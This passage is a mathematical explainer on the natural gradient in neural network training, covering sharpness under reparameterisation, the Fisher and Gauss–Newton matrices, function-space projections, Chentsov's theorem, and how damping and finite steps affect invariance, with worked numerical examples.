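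The other argument changes the parameters themselves. If θ = ζ(γ) and J is the Jacobian of ζ, the Hessian at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ in the new parameters. (Away from a minimum there is an extra term that involves the gradient.) For example, suppose a loss with one positive parameter θ has minima at θ = 1 and θ = 10, each with second derivative 1:

| Parameter | Second derivative at θ = 1 | Second derivative at θ = 10 |
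|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 1 |
| log θ | 1 | 100 |
| θ² | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

The second minimum is 100 times sharper than the first if the parameter is log θ, and 100 times flatter if it is θ², although the two functions stay the same.

These arguments show that sharpness alone cannot explain generalisation. They don't rule out a correlation between sharpness and generalisation among the minima that training reaches in one fixed parameterisation, because training might never reach the artificially sharp ones. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) still describes the basis for favouring flat minima as strong, but reports that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

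### Making sharpness independent of the parameters

Kristiadi and colleagues repair the second problem by including the metric G. Instead of H, they use the matrix G⁻¹H, which measures curvature relative to the chosen unit of length. A change of parameters turns H into JᵀHJ and G into JᵀGJ, so G⁻¹H becomes

(JᵀGJ)⁻¹JᵀHJ = J⁻¹(G⁻¹H)J.

The determinants of J⁻¹ and J cancel, so the determinant of G⁻¹H stays the same. Its trace and eigenvalues also stay the same. In the example above, if G = 1 when the parameter is θ, then both G and H at the second minimum become 100 when the parameter is log θ. Their ratio is still 1, so the two minima remain equally sharp.

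The trace and eigenvalues are more useful than the determinant in overparameterised networks. The two-weight network has a zero eigenvalue at every minimum, so its determinant is zero at all of them and cannot be used to distinguish them.

The repair does not address symmetry, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave for later work. In the two-weight network, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same function, but if G is the identity everywhere, the trace of G⁻¹H is still 13 at the first point and 37 at the second.

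It also leaves open which G to use. Someone who sets G = 1 in log θ will find the second minimum 100 times sharper than the first, and will get the same answer after any change of parameters. Both measures are invariant but give different results. Kristiadi and colleagues accept this and argue that invariance should not decide the choice of metric, since any metric gives invariant results when transformed correctly.

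One proposal is to take the metric from the optimiser, using the identity for gradient descent and a matrix based on the squares of past gradients for Adam. By this measure, Adam finds much sharper minima than stochastic gradient descent. However, each optimiser has a different metric, so part of the difference in sharpness may come from the metrics rather than the minima.

When a network fits its training data exactly under squared error, H equals the output-based metric from the first section if both use the same training inputs. With that metric as G, G⁻¹H is the identity in every direction that changes the training outputs and undefined in the others, where G has no inverse. This removes the symmetry problem in the two-weight network, where the sharpness is 1 at both (2, 3) and (1, 6). The drawback is that every exact fit is equally sharp in the directions that change the training outputs,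 including fits that make very different predictions on new data.

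## How the natural gradient is derived

### A penalty on KL divergence

The ordinary gradient step minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus a penalty, ‖d‖²/(2η), on the Euclidean length of the step. The natural gradient comes from the same calculation with a different penalty. Suppose each parameter vector θ defines a probability distribution P(θ), and the penalty is the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the step. The quantity to minimise is then

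∇h(θ)ᵀd + (1/η) KL(P(θ)‖P(θ + d)).

The KL divergence is usually a complicated function of the step d, but it simplifies when d is small. Pascanu and Bengio (2013), in *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks*, expand it as a Taylor series. Here p(y|θ) is the density, and all averages are over outcomes y drawn from the model itself.

- The constant term is zero, because a distribution has no divergence from itself.
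- The linear term is −E[∇log p]ᵀd. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, its average under p is the sum of ∇p over all outcomes. That sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so this term is zero too.
- The quadratic term is −½dᵀE[∇²log p]d, where ∇²log p is the matrix of second derivatives.

For small d, this leaves

KL(P(θ)‖P(θ + d)) ≈ ½dᵀFd, with F = −E[∇²log p(y|θ)].

F is the Fisher matrix. An equivalent formula is F = E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ], which makes dᵀFd the average squared change in the log-probability of an outcome, so it can never be negative. In both formulas the outcomes come from the model and not from the training data. (Putting the training labels in their place gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.)

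With this approximation, the quantity to minimise becomes

∇h(θ)ᵀd + dᵀFd/(2η).

Its derivative with respect to d is ∇h(θ) + Fd/η. Setting this to zero gives

d = −ηF⁻¹∇h(θ).

The vector F⁻¹∇h is the natural gradient. If F is the identity, the formula reduces to the ordinary gradient step.

Amari starts from a slightly different problem, as do Pascanu and Bengio. They fix the length of the step and look for the direction that lowers the loss most. This gives the same direction, but the fixed length keeps the step from shrinking as the gradient shrinks. Pascanu and Bengio absorb this difference into the learning rate. For small steps, the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence doesn't matter. *Some Comments and Discussion on Natural Gradient Methods* (Harvey, 2025) derives the same matrix from a symmetrised version of the divergence.

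The approximation is accurate only for small changes. If a model raises the probability of one of two outcomes from 0.1 to 0.11, the KL divergence is 0.000525 and the quadratic formula gives 0.000556, which is 6% too high. For a rise from 0.1 to 0.2, the formula's result is about 50% too high.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the same kind of formula on 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi made small changes to the models' internal activations and compared the resulting KL divergence with the quadratic prediction. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of the two had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Because the changes were to activations rather than weights, the results confirm the formula but don't show how large a weight update can be before the formula becomes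 inaccurate.

### Probability and log-odds again

In the earlier one-parameter example, the model gave probability p = 0.1 to the outcome that occurred, and the loss was −log p. An ordinary gradient step raised p by 10η if the parameter was p and by 0.081η if it was the log-odds z.

The Fisher matrix of this model is a single number, the Fisher information. If the parameter is p, the derivative of the log-probability is 1/p for the outcome that occurred and −1/(1 − p) for the other. Squaring these and averaging with probabilities p and 1 − p gives

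F = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)),

which is about 11.1 at p = 0.1. The derivative of the loss is −10, so the natural gradient step raises p by 10η/11.1 = 0.9η.

If the parameter is z, the two derivatives are 1 − p and −p, and the same calculation gives F = p(1 − p) = 0.09. The derivative of the loss is −0.9, so the step raises z by 0.9η/0.09 = 10η. A small change in z changes p by 0.09 times as much, so p again rises by 0.9η.

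The two Fisher informations differ by a factor of about 123, as did the ordinary steps. At this point, a small change in p changes the distribution far more than an equal change in z does, and dividing the gradient by F corrects for that.

At other probabilities, the natural step raises p by (1 − p)η, for example by 0.5η at p = 0.5 and by 0.99η at p = 0.01. Since 1 − p is the distance from p to 1, a small step covers a fraction η of that distance whatever the value of p.

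### The Fisher matrix of a network

For a network, the penalty is the KL divergence averaged over inputs. The network computes an output z = f(x, θ), which determines a distribution with density r(y|z). For a classifier, z might be the logits, the raw outputs that enter the softmax.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ∇log r, where J is the Jacobian of the output and the gradient on the right is with respect to z. Substituting this into the definition of F gives

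F = average over x of JᵀF_R J.

F_R is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution with respect to z. If the network has n parameters and m outputs, F is n × n and F_R is m × m. When the formula is read from the right, J turns a parameter step into a change in output, and F_R then measures how much that change alters the prediction.

For squared error, with Gaussian predictions of fixed standard deviation σ, F_R is the identity divided by σ², and F is the average of JᵀJ divided by σ². When σ = 1, F is the output-based metric from the first section, so the size of a step under the natural gradient is the L² change in the outputs.

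For a binary classifier whose output is the log-odds, F_R is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the positive class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same small change in the log-odds adds about 25 times as much to the squared length on an input with p = 0.5 as on one with p = 0.99.

Amari calculated F exactly for a single unit with a tanh output, Gaussian noise on the output and standard Gaussian inputs. This requires computing only two numbers, c₂ for the effect of changing the length of the weight vector and c₁ for the effect of turning it in any perpendicular direction. When the weight vector is long, tanh is nearly flat for most inputs and c₂ is much smaller than c₁. The natural gradient then scales up changes of length relative to changes of direction, because changes of length affect the outputs less.

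This solution depends on the simple model. Martens points out that nobody has shown how to do such a calculation for networks with even one hidden layer in high dimensions. The usual substitute is to average over the training inputs instead of the full input distribution.

### The Gauss–Newton matrix

Another route to almost the same matrix starts from the curvature of the loss. The Hessian H of the training loss is a sum of two parts:

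H = (1/N) Σᵢ [JᵀH_L J + Σⱼ (∂L/∂zⱼ)∇²fⱼ].

H_L holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and fⱼ is the j-th output. The first part comes from the curvature of the loss function and the second from the curvature of the network. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first part. Replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current parameters removes the second.

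It has the same form as the Fisher matrix, with H_L in place of F_R. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the label, F_R is the average of H_L over labels drawn from the model's own prediction. The two matrices are therefore equal whenever H_L is the same for every label. Martens shows that this holds if the output distribution belongs to an exponential family and the network's outputs are its natural parameters. Two common cases meet this condition:

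- squared error, where the output is the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance
- cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct class, where the outputs are logits.

The second case fails if the softmax is counted as part of the network, so that the outputs are probabilities. In the running example with p as the output, H_L is 1/p² = 100 for the outcome that occurred and 1/(1 − p)² ≈ 1.23 for the other. Their average, weighted by the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, is the Fisher information, 11.1. But the Gauss–Newton matrix uses only the observed label, so it is 100, and its step raises p by 0.1η where the natural gradient step raises it by 0.9η. With the log-odds as the output, H_L is 0.09 for both labels and the two methods agree.

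The Fisher matrix also exists in some cases where the Gauss–Newton matrix does not. For example, if a network predicts both the mean and the log variance of a Gaussian, the loss is not convex in the outputs. The definition of the Gauss–Newton matrix requires this convexity, but F is still well defined without it.

When the matrices are equal, the natural gradient step with η = 1 minimises a quadratic approximation of the loss. The full Hessian would give a more accurate approximation nearby, but it may have no minimum. In the two-weight network at (1, 6), with the single training pair x = 1, y = 5, the matrices are:

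| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 36, 7 | 7, 1 |
| Gauss–Newton and Fisher (σ = 1) | 36, 6 | 6, 1 |

Along the direction d = (1, −6), the quadratic form dᵀHd is −12, so the quadratic approximation built from the Hessian H falls without limit. With the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of H, the quadratic form is 0 along d and is not negative in any direction.

### The step as a projection in function space

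Müller and Zeinhofer (2024) reverse the usual order of the derivation in *Position*, a paper about training networks to solve scientific problems. They first choose how the function should change if it could change freely, then look for the parameter step that comes closest to producing that change.

For squared error, the ideal change at a training input is y − f(x), which removes the whole error. A parameter step d changes the output by about Jd. The best step therefore minimises the average of

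‖Jd − (y − f(x))‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives Gd = −∇h, where G is the average of JᵀJ. If G has an inverse, then d = −G⁻¹∇h, which is the natural gradient step with η = 1 and σ = 1.

The changes Jd that the parameters can produce form a flat space called the tangent space of the model at the current function. The point in that space closest to the ideal change is the orthogonal projection of the ideal change onto the space. Müller and Zeinhofer prove that a natural gradient step moves the function by η times this projection, plus an error that shrinks with the square of the step size.

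Suppose the two-weight network computes 6x. Its outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 are 6 and 12, and the targets are 5 and 13, so the ideal changes are −1 and +1. But the network can only change its slope, which moves the second output twice as far as the first. The available changes are therefore multiples of (1, 2), and the projection of (−1, 1) onto this direction is (0.2, 0.4). The natural gradient moves the slope towards 6.2, which is also the slope with the lowest squared error. This takes the first output further from its target, but the squared error of the second output falls by more than that of the first rises.

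Many parameter steps achieve this. At (1, 6), a step (d₁, d₂) changes the slope by about 6d₁ + d₂, so (0, 0.2) and (0.033, 0) both change it by about 0.2. F has no inverse here, and Gd = −∇h has infinitely many solutions. A generalised inverse picks one of them. The most common choice, the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, gives the solution of smallest Euclidean length. Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, prove that, to first order, the function moves along the same projection whichever generalised inverse one uses.

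With the single pair x = 1, y = 5 and η = 0.01, an ordinary gradient step takes the slope from 6 to about 5.63 if the weights are (1, 6) and to 5.87 if they are (2, 3). A natural gradient step with the pseudo-inverse takes it to 5.99 in both cases, a hundredth of the way to the target of 5.

Martens extends the least-squares reading to other losses. Up to a constant, the quadratic approximation that the step minimises is the average over training examples of

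½(Jd − t)ᵀF_R(Jd − t), with t = F_R⁻¹∇log r(y|z).

The vector t is the desired change in the output for that example. It is a natural gradient step taken directly in the output, as if each example's output could move independently. For squared error, t is y − f(x). For a binary classifier that assigns probability p to the correct label, the desired change in the log-odds has size 1/p, which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.1. The desired change is therefore large for badly wrong examples, but the fit gives them less weight because it multiplies each squared discrepancy by F_R, which is 0.09 at p = 0.1 and 0.25 at p = 0.5.

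Under the same formula, the predicted improvement is greatest if every output changes exactly as desired. In the example with two inputs, that would lower the training loss from 0.5 to 0, but the best available slope lowers it only to 0.45. An overparameterised network can often make all the desired changes on its training data at once, and the projection then leaves them unchanged.

This interpretation holds only if the gradient and F are computed from the same training examples. If F uses other inputs, the step is still steepest descent under a KL penalty, but no longer a least-squares fit to the desired changes on the training data.

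Harvey relates the projection view to the tangent kernel, which describes how the function moves under gradient descent on the parameters. To derive the natural gradient, one starts instead with gradient descent on the function and works out how the parameters should move. For some models, the ordinary gradient is already the natural gradient. One example, under squared error, is a weighted sum of fixed functions with the weights as parameters, where over the data each function has mean square 1 and the average product of any two different functions is zero. The average of JᵀJ is then the identity, so the two gradients are equal.

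### Why the Fisher metric

Kristiadi and colleagues observed that any metric gives the same results in every parameterisation if one converts it correctly, so this invariance is not enough to single out the Fisher metric. The usual argument for the Fisher metric relies on a different kind of invariance, which concerns the data.

Suppose a model gives two outcomes the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. If we flip a fair coin whenever the second outcome occurs and record the result, there are three outcomes, with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The coin flip doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the new records contain no more information about them. A sensible measure of the distance between two models should therefore be the same with or without the coin flips.

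Consider a step that raises the first probability by 0.01. On a set of outcomes with probabilities pₛ, the Fisher metric gives a change uₛ the squared length Σ uₛ²/pₛ:

| Squared length | Two outcomes | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, Σ uₛ² | 0.0002 | 0.00015 |
| Fisher, Σ uₛ²/pₛ | 0.00111 | 0.00111 |

Splitting the outcome shortens the step by the Euclidean measure but not by the Fisher measure.

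Nikolai Chentsov proved that, on finite sets of outcomes, the Fisher metric is the only one with this property, up to multiplication by a constant. The constant makes no difference in training, because adjusting the learning rate can cancel it. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) states the condition in terms of sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that keep all the information about which distribution in the model produced it. In the example, the original two-way outcome is a sufficient statistic for the three-way record. Chentsov's theorem requires the metric to be defined on every model with finitely many outcomes and to be unchanged by every sufficient statistic. The version in *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) also requires continuity, and Chentsov considered only distributions that give every outcome a positive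 probability.

Many models have continuous outcomes, which the original theorem does not cover. Later mathematicians extended it to such models by adding other assumptions. Ay and colleagues covered smooth spaces of outcomes by requiring invariance under all sufficient statistics, including discontinuous ones. Bauer and colleagues required invariance only under smooth, invertible changes of the data, but their metric must be defined on all smooth positive densities on a compact space of at least two dimensions. Dowty's version applies to a single exponential family and the models derived from it by taking repeated independent samples.

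Dowty points out that the two more general results do not rule out that a particular model might have another natural metric, one that does not extend to all the unrelated distributions those theorems cover. Amari's description of the Fisher matrix as the only invariant metric is therefore correct only under conditions like those the theorems assume. None of the theorems involves a loss function or the progress of training. They justify the Fisher metric as a measure of statistical difference, but they do not show whether it is also the best measure for choosing a training step.

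### The choice of inputs

A network that predicts y from x has a separate Fisher metric for each input, and these metrics must be averaged over some distribution of inputs. The original theorem does not specify that distribution, and Pascanu and Bengio leave it as a free choice. It would usually be the distribution of the training inputs, but they suggest that one could give more weight to inputs that need closer attention.

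The choice affects the direction of the step as well as its length. Take the model f(x) = a + bx with squared error, and suppose it predicts 1 too much on a training example at x = 1. The gradient with respect to (a, b) is (1, 1). With σ = 1, F is the average of the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, x²):

| Inputs used for F | F | Natural gradient | Amount by which the step lowers f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
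| −1 and 1 | diagonal, 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | η(1 + x) |
| −10 and 10 | diagonal, 1 and 100 | (1, 0.01) | η(1 + 0.01x) |

In the first case the step changes the slope and the intercept equally. In the second, changing the slope would move the predictions at −10 and 10 a long way, so the step lowers the whole line almost evenly. The training example and its gradient are the same in both cases.

Estimating F requires inputs but no labels, because the outcomes come from the model's own predictive distribution. One can therefore use unlabelled data or a held-out set. Pascanu and Bengio note that estimating the Hessian of the loss on different examples from the gradient would be harder to justify, because the two would then be derivatives of different functions.

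The weights matter especially in reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, describe several natural gradients for the same problem. The best-known version, due to Sham Kakade, weights the Fisher metric for each state by how often the current policy visits it, so the weights change with the policy. One attempt to extend Chentsov's argument to conditional probabilities gives every state equal weight, and such arguments do not fully recover Kakade's weights. Another version, by Morimura and colleagues, applies the Fisher metric to the joint distribution of states and actions. Müller and Montúfar conclude that even a specific problem may not have a unique natural gradient.

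### Other function-space metrics

The derivation works for any metric on function space. Each entry of a matrix G is the inner product, under the chosen metric, of the changes in the function produced by two parameters. The step is −ηG⁺∇h, where G⁺ is a generalised inverse of G. This step again follows a projection of the ideal change, but both the ideal change and which achievable change is closest to it now depend on the new metric.

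In the running example, we could use the L² metric on probabilities, which gives a change in p its ordinary length. If the parameter is p, then G = 1 and the step raises p by 10η. If the parameter is the log-odds, then G = 0.09² = 0.0081 and the step raises z by 0.9η/0.0081 ≈ 111η, which again raises p by 10η. As with the Fisher metric, the change in p is the same in both parameterisations, but it is about 11 times as large as the change the Fisher metric gives.

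The Wasserstein metric is based on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, so it depends on the distance between outcomes. The Fisher metric on a set of labels treats them as unrelated, so moving 1% of the probability from "dog" to "wolf" counts the same as moving it from "dog" to "lorry" if "wolf" and "lorry" are equally likely. For two Gaussians with equal spread and means 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance is 1 whatever the spread, while the KL divergence in the earlier example was 50 for the narrow pair and 0.005 for the broad pair. The Fisher metric is preferable if the aim is to tell the distributions apart, and the Wasserstein metric if the aim is to keep the predicted values close.

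A metric can also come from the loss itself. If the loss is convex as a function of the outputs, its second derivative in function space can serve as the metric, and the ideal change is then a Newton step. For KL-divergence losses, this again gives the Fisher metric near the optimum.

*Achieving High Accuracy with PINNs via Energy Natural Gradient Descent* (Müller and Zeinhofer, 2023) applies the natural gradient to differential equations. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) represents the solution u of an equation. The residual is the amount by which u fails to satisfy the equation, and the loss is the average squared residual plus a similar term for the boundary conditions. For a linear equation, the energy metric measures a change in u by how much it changes these residuals. In the Poisson equation, the residual contains second derivatives of u, so a ripple with ten times the frequency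 and the same height changes it 100 times as much. The L² metric treats the two ripples as equally large. With the energy metric, the ideal change in u for a linear equation is exactly the remaining error in u.

They tested the method on a two-dimensional Poisson equation with a known solution, using a small network with 64 hidden units and ten random starts. They also tried a Sobolev metric, which measures changes in the function together with changes in its derivatives:

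| Method | Steps | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, energy metric | 500 | 0.00000024 |
| BFGS, which estimates curvature from past gradients | 500 | 0.00044 |
| Adam | 200,000 | 0.0011 |
| Gradient descent | 200,000 | 0.0082 |
| Natural gradient, Sobolev metric | 500 | 1.2 |

The Sobolev version had an error of 1, which is as large as the solution itself, so it did not converge. Both natural gradients used function space and exact matrices and differed only in their metric. The network was small enough for the exact calculation to take little compute.

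For these losses, the energy natural gradient is the Gauss–Newton method, as *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) notes. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Biot's Model via Fixed-Stress Splitting* (2026) uses this method for a model of fluid flow through a deformable porous material.

The Sobolev metric can work well on some problems. On a nonlinear equation in one dimension, Müller and Zeinhofer found median errors of about 10⁻⁸ with both metrics, which are very similar for that problem. With each metric, at least one of the ten starting points led to failure, with an error of 1.0.

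## When the natural gradient is invariant and when it is not

In the running example, a natural gradient step raised p by 0.9η whether the parameter was the probability p or the log-odds z. The two parameterisations agree exactly only when the step is infinitely small and the Fisher matrix is unaltered. Practical methods take finite steps and usually alter the matrix.

### The condition for invariance

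Martens gives a proof of the invariance that needs little more than the chain rule. As before, one person trains with parameters θ and another with γ, where θ = ζ(γ) and J is the Jacobian of ζ. Each now multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix, B_θ or B_γ. The first person's step is

−ηB_θ⁻¹∇h.

The second person's gradient is Jᵀ∇h, so the step in γ is −ηB_γ⁻¹Jᵀ∇h. This moves θ by approximately

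−ηJB_γ⁻¹Jᵀ∇h.

The two steps agree if

B_γ = JᵀB_θJ,

because the inverse of the right-hand side is J⁻¹B_θ⁻¹(Jᵀ)⁻¹, and the outer factors then cancel. Ordinary gradient descent uses the identity for both matrices, so it meets the condition only if JᵀJ = I.

Both people follow the same path through function space if the condition holds at every θ, they start from the same function, and their steps are infinitely small. In the running example, that path is 1 − p = 0.9e^(−t), where t is the sum of the learning rates so far.

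### Which matrices meet the condition

Many matrices meet it. Let J_f be the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and take any matrix of the form

B_θ = average of J_fᵀAJ_f,

where A depends only on the training example and the network's current output. A change of parameters replaces J_f with J_fJ and leaves A alone, so B_γ = JᵀB_θJ. The Fisher matrix has this form with A = F_R, and the Gauss–Newton matrix has it with A = H_L. The empirical Fisher has it too, with A = ∇L∇Lᵀ, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. (Martens assumes that A is invertible, which ∇L∇Lᵀ is not when there are several outputs, but this step of the proof never inverts A.)

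The Hessian H does not have this form. In the new parameters it becomes

JᵀHJ + Σⱼ (∂h/∂θⱼ)∇²ζⱼ.

The second term vanishes where the gradient is zero. It also vanishes if ζ is affine, meaning that each old parameter is a weighted sum of the new ones plus a constant. Otherwise the Hessian generally fails the condition. In the running example, with p = 0.1 and loss −log p, the results are:

| Matrix | Value if p is the parameter | Value if z is the parameter | Rise in p (parameter p) | Rise in p (parameter z) |
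|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 11.1 | 0.09 | 0.9η | 0.9η |
| Gauss–Newton, with p as the output | 100 | 0.81 | 0.1η | 0.1η |
| Empirical Fisher | 100 | 0.81 | 0.1η | 0.1η |
| Hessian | 100 | 0.09 | 0.1η | 0.9η |

JᵀHJ is 0.0081 × 100 = 0.81 and the extra term is −0.72, so the transformed Hessian is 0.09. Newton's method uses the Hessian, so it takes a step nine times as large in one parameterisation as in the other.

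The Gauss–Newton matrix is invariant under a change of parameters, but it depends on where the computation is split into network and loss. If the log-odds were the network's output, the Gauss–Newton row would match the Fisher row. The Fisher matrix depends only on the predictive distribution, so it gives the same result for any split.

### Finite steps

A step of finite size travels along a straight line in the parameters, and a line that is straight in one set of parameters is usually curved in another. Martens bounds the resulting disagreement. If the matrices meet the condition and d is the step in γ, the two people's new values of θ differ by at most

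‖ζ(γ + d) − (ζ(γ) + Jd)‖.

This is the distance between ζ and its linear approximation, measured at the end of the step. It shrinks with the square of the step length if ζ is smooth, and it is zero if ζ is affine.

Exact invariance under affine changes is useful. Converting minutes to seconds multiplied an ordinary gradient step by 3,600 in the earlier example, but it has no effect on a natural gradient step of any size. Shifting and rescaling a network's inputs also has no effect, provided the first layer has biases, because an affine change in that layer's parameters compensates for it. Weight normalisation is not an affine change, so this exact invariance does not extend to it.

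The map from log-odds to probability is not affine either. At p = 0.1, the natural gradient step adds 0.9η to p if the parameter is p, and 10η to z if the parameter is the log-odds z. With η = 0.01, the new probabilities are 0.1090 and 0.1094. With η = 0.5, they are 0.55 and 0.943. Both exceed 0.454, the value that infinitely small steps would reach at t = 0.5.

Smaller steps reduce the difference between the two parameterisations. Ten steps with η = 0.05 cover the same stretch of the path as one step with η = 0.5. They end at 0.461 if the parameter is p and at 0.477 if it is z.

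Step size therefore matters in practice. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* points out that applications often set the natural gradient's learning rate near 1, because the step then minimises a quadratic approximation of the loss, as in Newton's method. Good progress per step and close invariance require different learning rates.

### Higher-order corrections

The same paper treats training as the numerical solution of a differential equation, dθ/dt = −F⁻¹∇h. The exact solution is invariant. A natural gradient step approximates it with Euler's method, the simplest approach, which assumes the current velocity stays constant throughout the step. The paper proposes two kinds of improvement.

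The midpoint method takes half a step, recomputes the gradient and the Fisher matrix there, returns to the start and takes a full step with the new values. Its error over a fixed stretch of the path shrinks with the square of the step size, while the error of the ordinary natural gradient shrinks only in proportion to the step size.

The other improvement is to start in the natural gradient direction and follow, for a fixed distance, a geodesic, which is a path that is locally the shortest under the Fisher metric. Lengths under that metric do not depend on the parameters, so the end point is exactly the same in every parameterisation. This finite step is therefore invariant, but it does not exactly follow the solution of the differential equation. In the running example with η = 0.5, it takes p to 0.771, against 0.454 for the exact solution.

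Computing a geodesic is intractable for most models, so the paper adds only the first correction for the geodesic's curvature, which depends on how the Fisher matrix varies with the parameters. The corrected steps approach the invariant geodesic steps at a second-order rate, while plain natural gradient steps approach them at a first-order rate.

These rates describe small steps only. In the running example, the new values of p are:

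| Method | η = 0.1, parameter p | η = 0.1, parameter z | η = 0.5, parameter p | η = 0.5, parameter z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.190 | 0.232 | 0.550 | 0.943 |
| Midpoint | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.438 | 0.210 |
| Geodesic correction | 0.208 | 0.198 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

At η = 0.1, both corrections shrink the gap between the parameterisations to about a quarter. At η = 0.5, the geodesic correction widens the gap, because it moves p to 1 in one parameterisation and cancels the step in the other.

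The paper's own test was more favourable. It fitted the shape and rate of a gamma distribution to 10,000 samples from a gamma distribution where both were 20. Training started with both at 1 and used η = 0.5. The test compared four parameterisations, including ones that replaced the rate with its reciprocal or its cube root. The path of the plain natural gradient depended on the parameterisation. The midpoint and geodesic methods were less sensitive to it and converged faster.

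Each of these corrected steps takes about twice as much computation as a plain one. One version of the geodesic correction needs less because it estimates the velocity from the previous step, which avoids solving a second system of equations with the Fisher matrix. The paper attributes the faster convergence to better invariance. But the corrections also use information about how the Fisher matrix changes, which could help for reasons other than invariance, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

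### Damping

Most practical methods add a multiple of the identity to the Fisher matrix before inverting it, so the step becomes

−η(F + λI)⁻¹∇h.

This damping breaks the invariance even for infinitely small steps. To meet Martens's condition, the second person must use JᵀFJ + λJᵀJ, but the usual damping gives JᵀFJ + λI. The two are equal only if JᵀJ = I, the same condition under which ordinary gradient descent is invariant, so even a change of units now affects the step.

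In the running example with λ = 0.1, the matrix for p goes from 11.1 to 11.2 and the matrix for z from 0.09 to 0.19. The damping hardly affects the first but more than doubles the second:

| λ | Rise in p if p is the parameter | Rise in p if z is the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90η | 0.90η |
| 0.001 | 0.90η | 0.89η |
| 0.1 | 0.89η | 0.43η |
| 10 | 0.47η | 0.008η |

As the damping λ grows, the step approaches −(η/λ)∇h, an ordinary gradient step with a smaller learning rate. Increasing λ therefore moves the method gradually from the natural gradient towards gradient descent, so the step again depends on the parameterisation.

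People still use damping because the undamped step can be very large. If a direction in parameter space barely affects the predictions, F has a very small eigenvalue for that direction and its inverse has a very large one. The step then goes far outside the region where the quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate.

Suppose the log-odds model gives the correct outcome a probability p of 0.01. With η = 0.5, the undamped step adds 50 to the log-odds, and p becomes indistinguishable from 1. With damping λ = 0.1, the step adds 4.5 and p rises to 0.48, which is much closer to the 0.40 that infinitely small steps would reach.

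A smaller learning rate would also shorten the step, but Martens objects that it does so by the same factor in every direction, including those where the step was already a reasonable length or too short. Damping instead multiplies the step along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue e by e/(e + λ). With λ = 0.1, this factor is 0.99 for an eigenvalue of 10 and 0.01 for an eigenvalue of 0.001.

Martens reports supporting evidence from Hessian-free optimisation, which applies damping to the Gauss–Newton matrix. Damped updates made much more progress than undamped ones, even when the undamped updates used the best possible learning rate. The accuracy of the quadratic approximation changes during training, so no single λ works throughout, and Martens recommends adjusting it.

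Practical changes other than damping also reduce invariance. For example, Adam and K-FAC use simplified matrices, so their updates are invariant only under narrower classes of parameter changes.

### Overparameterised models

The proof above inverts B_θ, which is impossible when F is singular, as it is in an overparameterised network. Martens shows that the natural gradient still makes sense if F and the gradient are computed from the same examples and each F_R is invertible. The quadratic approximation then has a minimum, though many steps may reach it, and the pseudo-inverse gives the shortest one.

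Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that the natural gradient moves the model in the same way, to first order, under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, although the movement of the parameters themselves does not stay the same.

Their numerical example has two parameters, an output ξ₁ + ξ₂ and a loss equal to the square of the output. At ξ = (2, 1) the output is 3, and any step whose entries add up to −6η is a valid natural gradient step. The pseudo-inverse gives the shortest of these, −η(3, 3). If ξ₁ is replaced with 2θ₁ and ξ₂ is unchanged, the pseudo-inverse gives the shortest step in the new parameters, which is −η(4.8, 1.2) in the old ones. Both steps reduce the output by 6η.

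Van Oostrum and colleagues argue that how the model moves is what matters, because the parameters affect performance only through the model. This is reasonable, but the result covers only the outputs that the metric measures. If F uses only the training inputs, predictions on other inputs can still depend on the parameterisation.

For example, suppose the model f(x) = a + bx has one training example, at x = 1, where its prediction is 1 too high, and F is computed from that example alone. With parameters a and b, the pseudo-inverse of F gives the step −η(0.5, 0.5), so f(1) falls by η and f(3) by 2η. With parameters a and c, where b = 10c, f(1) again falls by η, but f(3) falls by 2.98η. Finite step size does not cause this difference, because the change of parameters is linear. The difference would disappear if F were computed from two or more different inputs, because F would then be invertible.

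### Two parameterisations that disagree

Even the invariance on the model requires a smooth, invertible map between the two sets of parameters, and that map must take one of the parameter vectors being compared to the other. Two parameterisations can describe the same set of functions, and their current parameter vectors can give the same function, without meeting this requirement.

Van Oostrum and colleagues give the example of a curve that crosses itself. Each point in the plane represents a possible model, and the available models are the points (sin 2ξ, sin ξ), with ξ running from slightly below 0 to slightly above π. The curve passes through (0, 0) twice, at ξ = 0 in the direction (2, 1) and at ξ = π in the direction (2, −1). A second parameterisation, θ = π − ξ, traces the same curve backwards.

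When the parameter is 0 in each case, both models are at (0, 0), but the first can move only along (2, 1) and the second only along (2, −1). If the ideal change is (1, 0), its projections are (0.8, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.4), so one model moves up and the other down. The theorem still holds because the change of parameters maps ξ = 0 to θ = π, not θ = 0.

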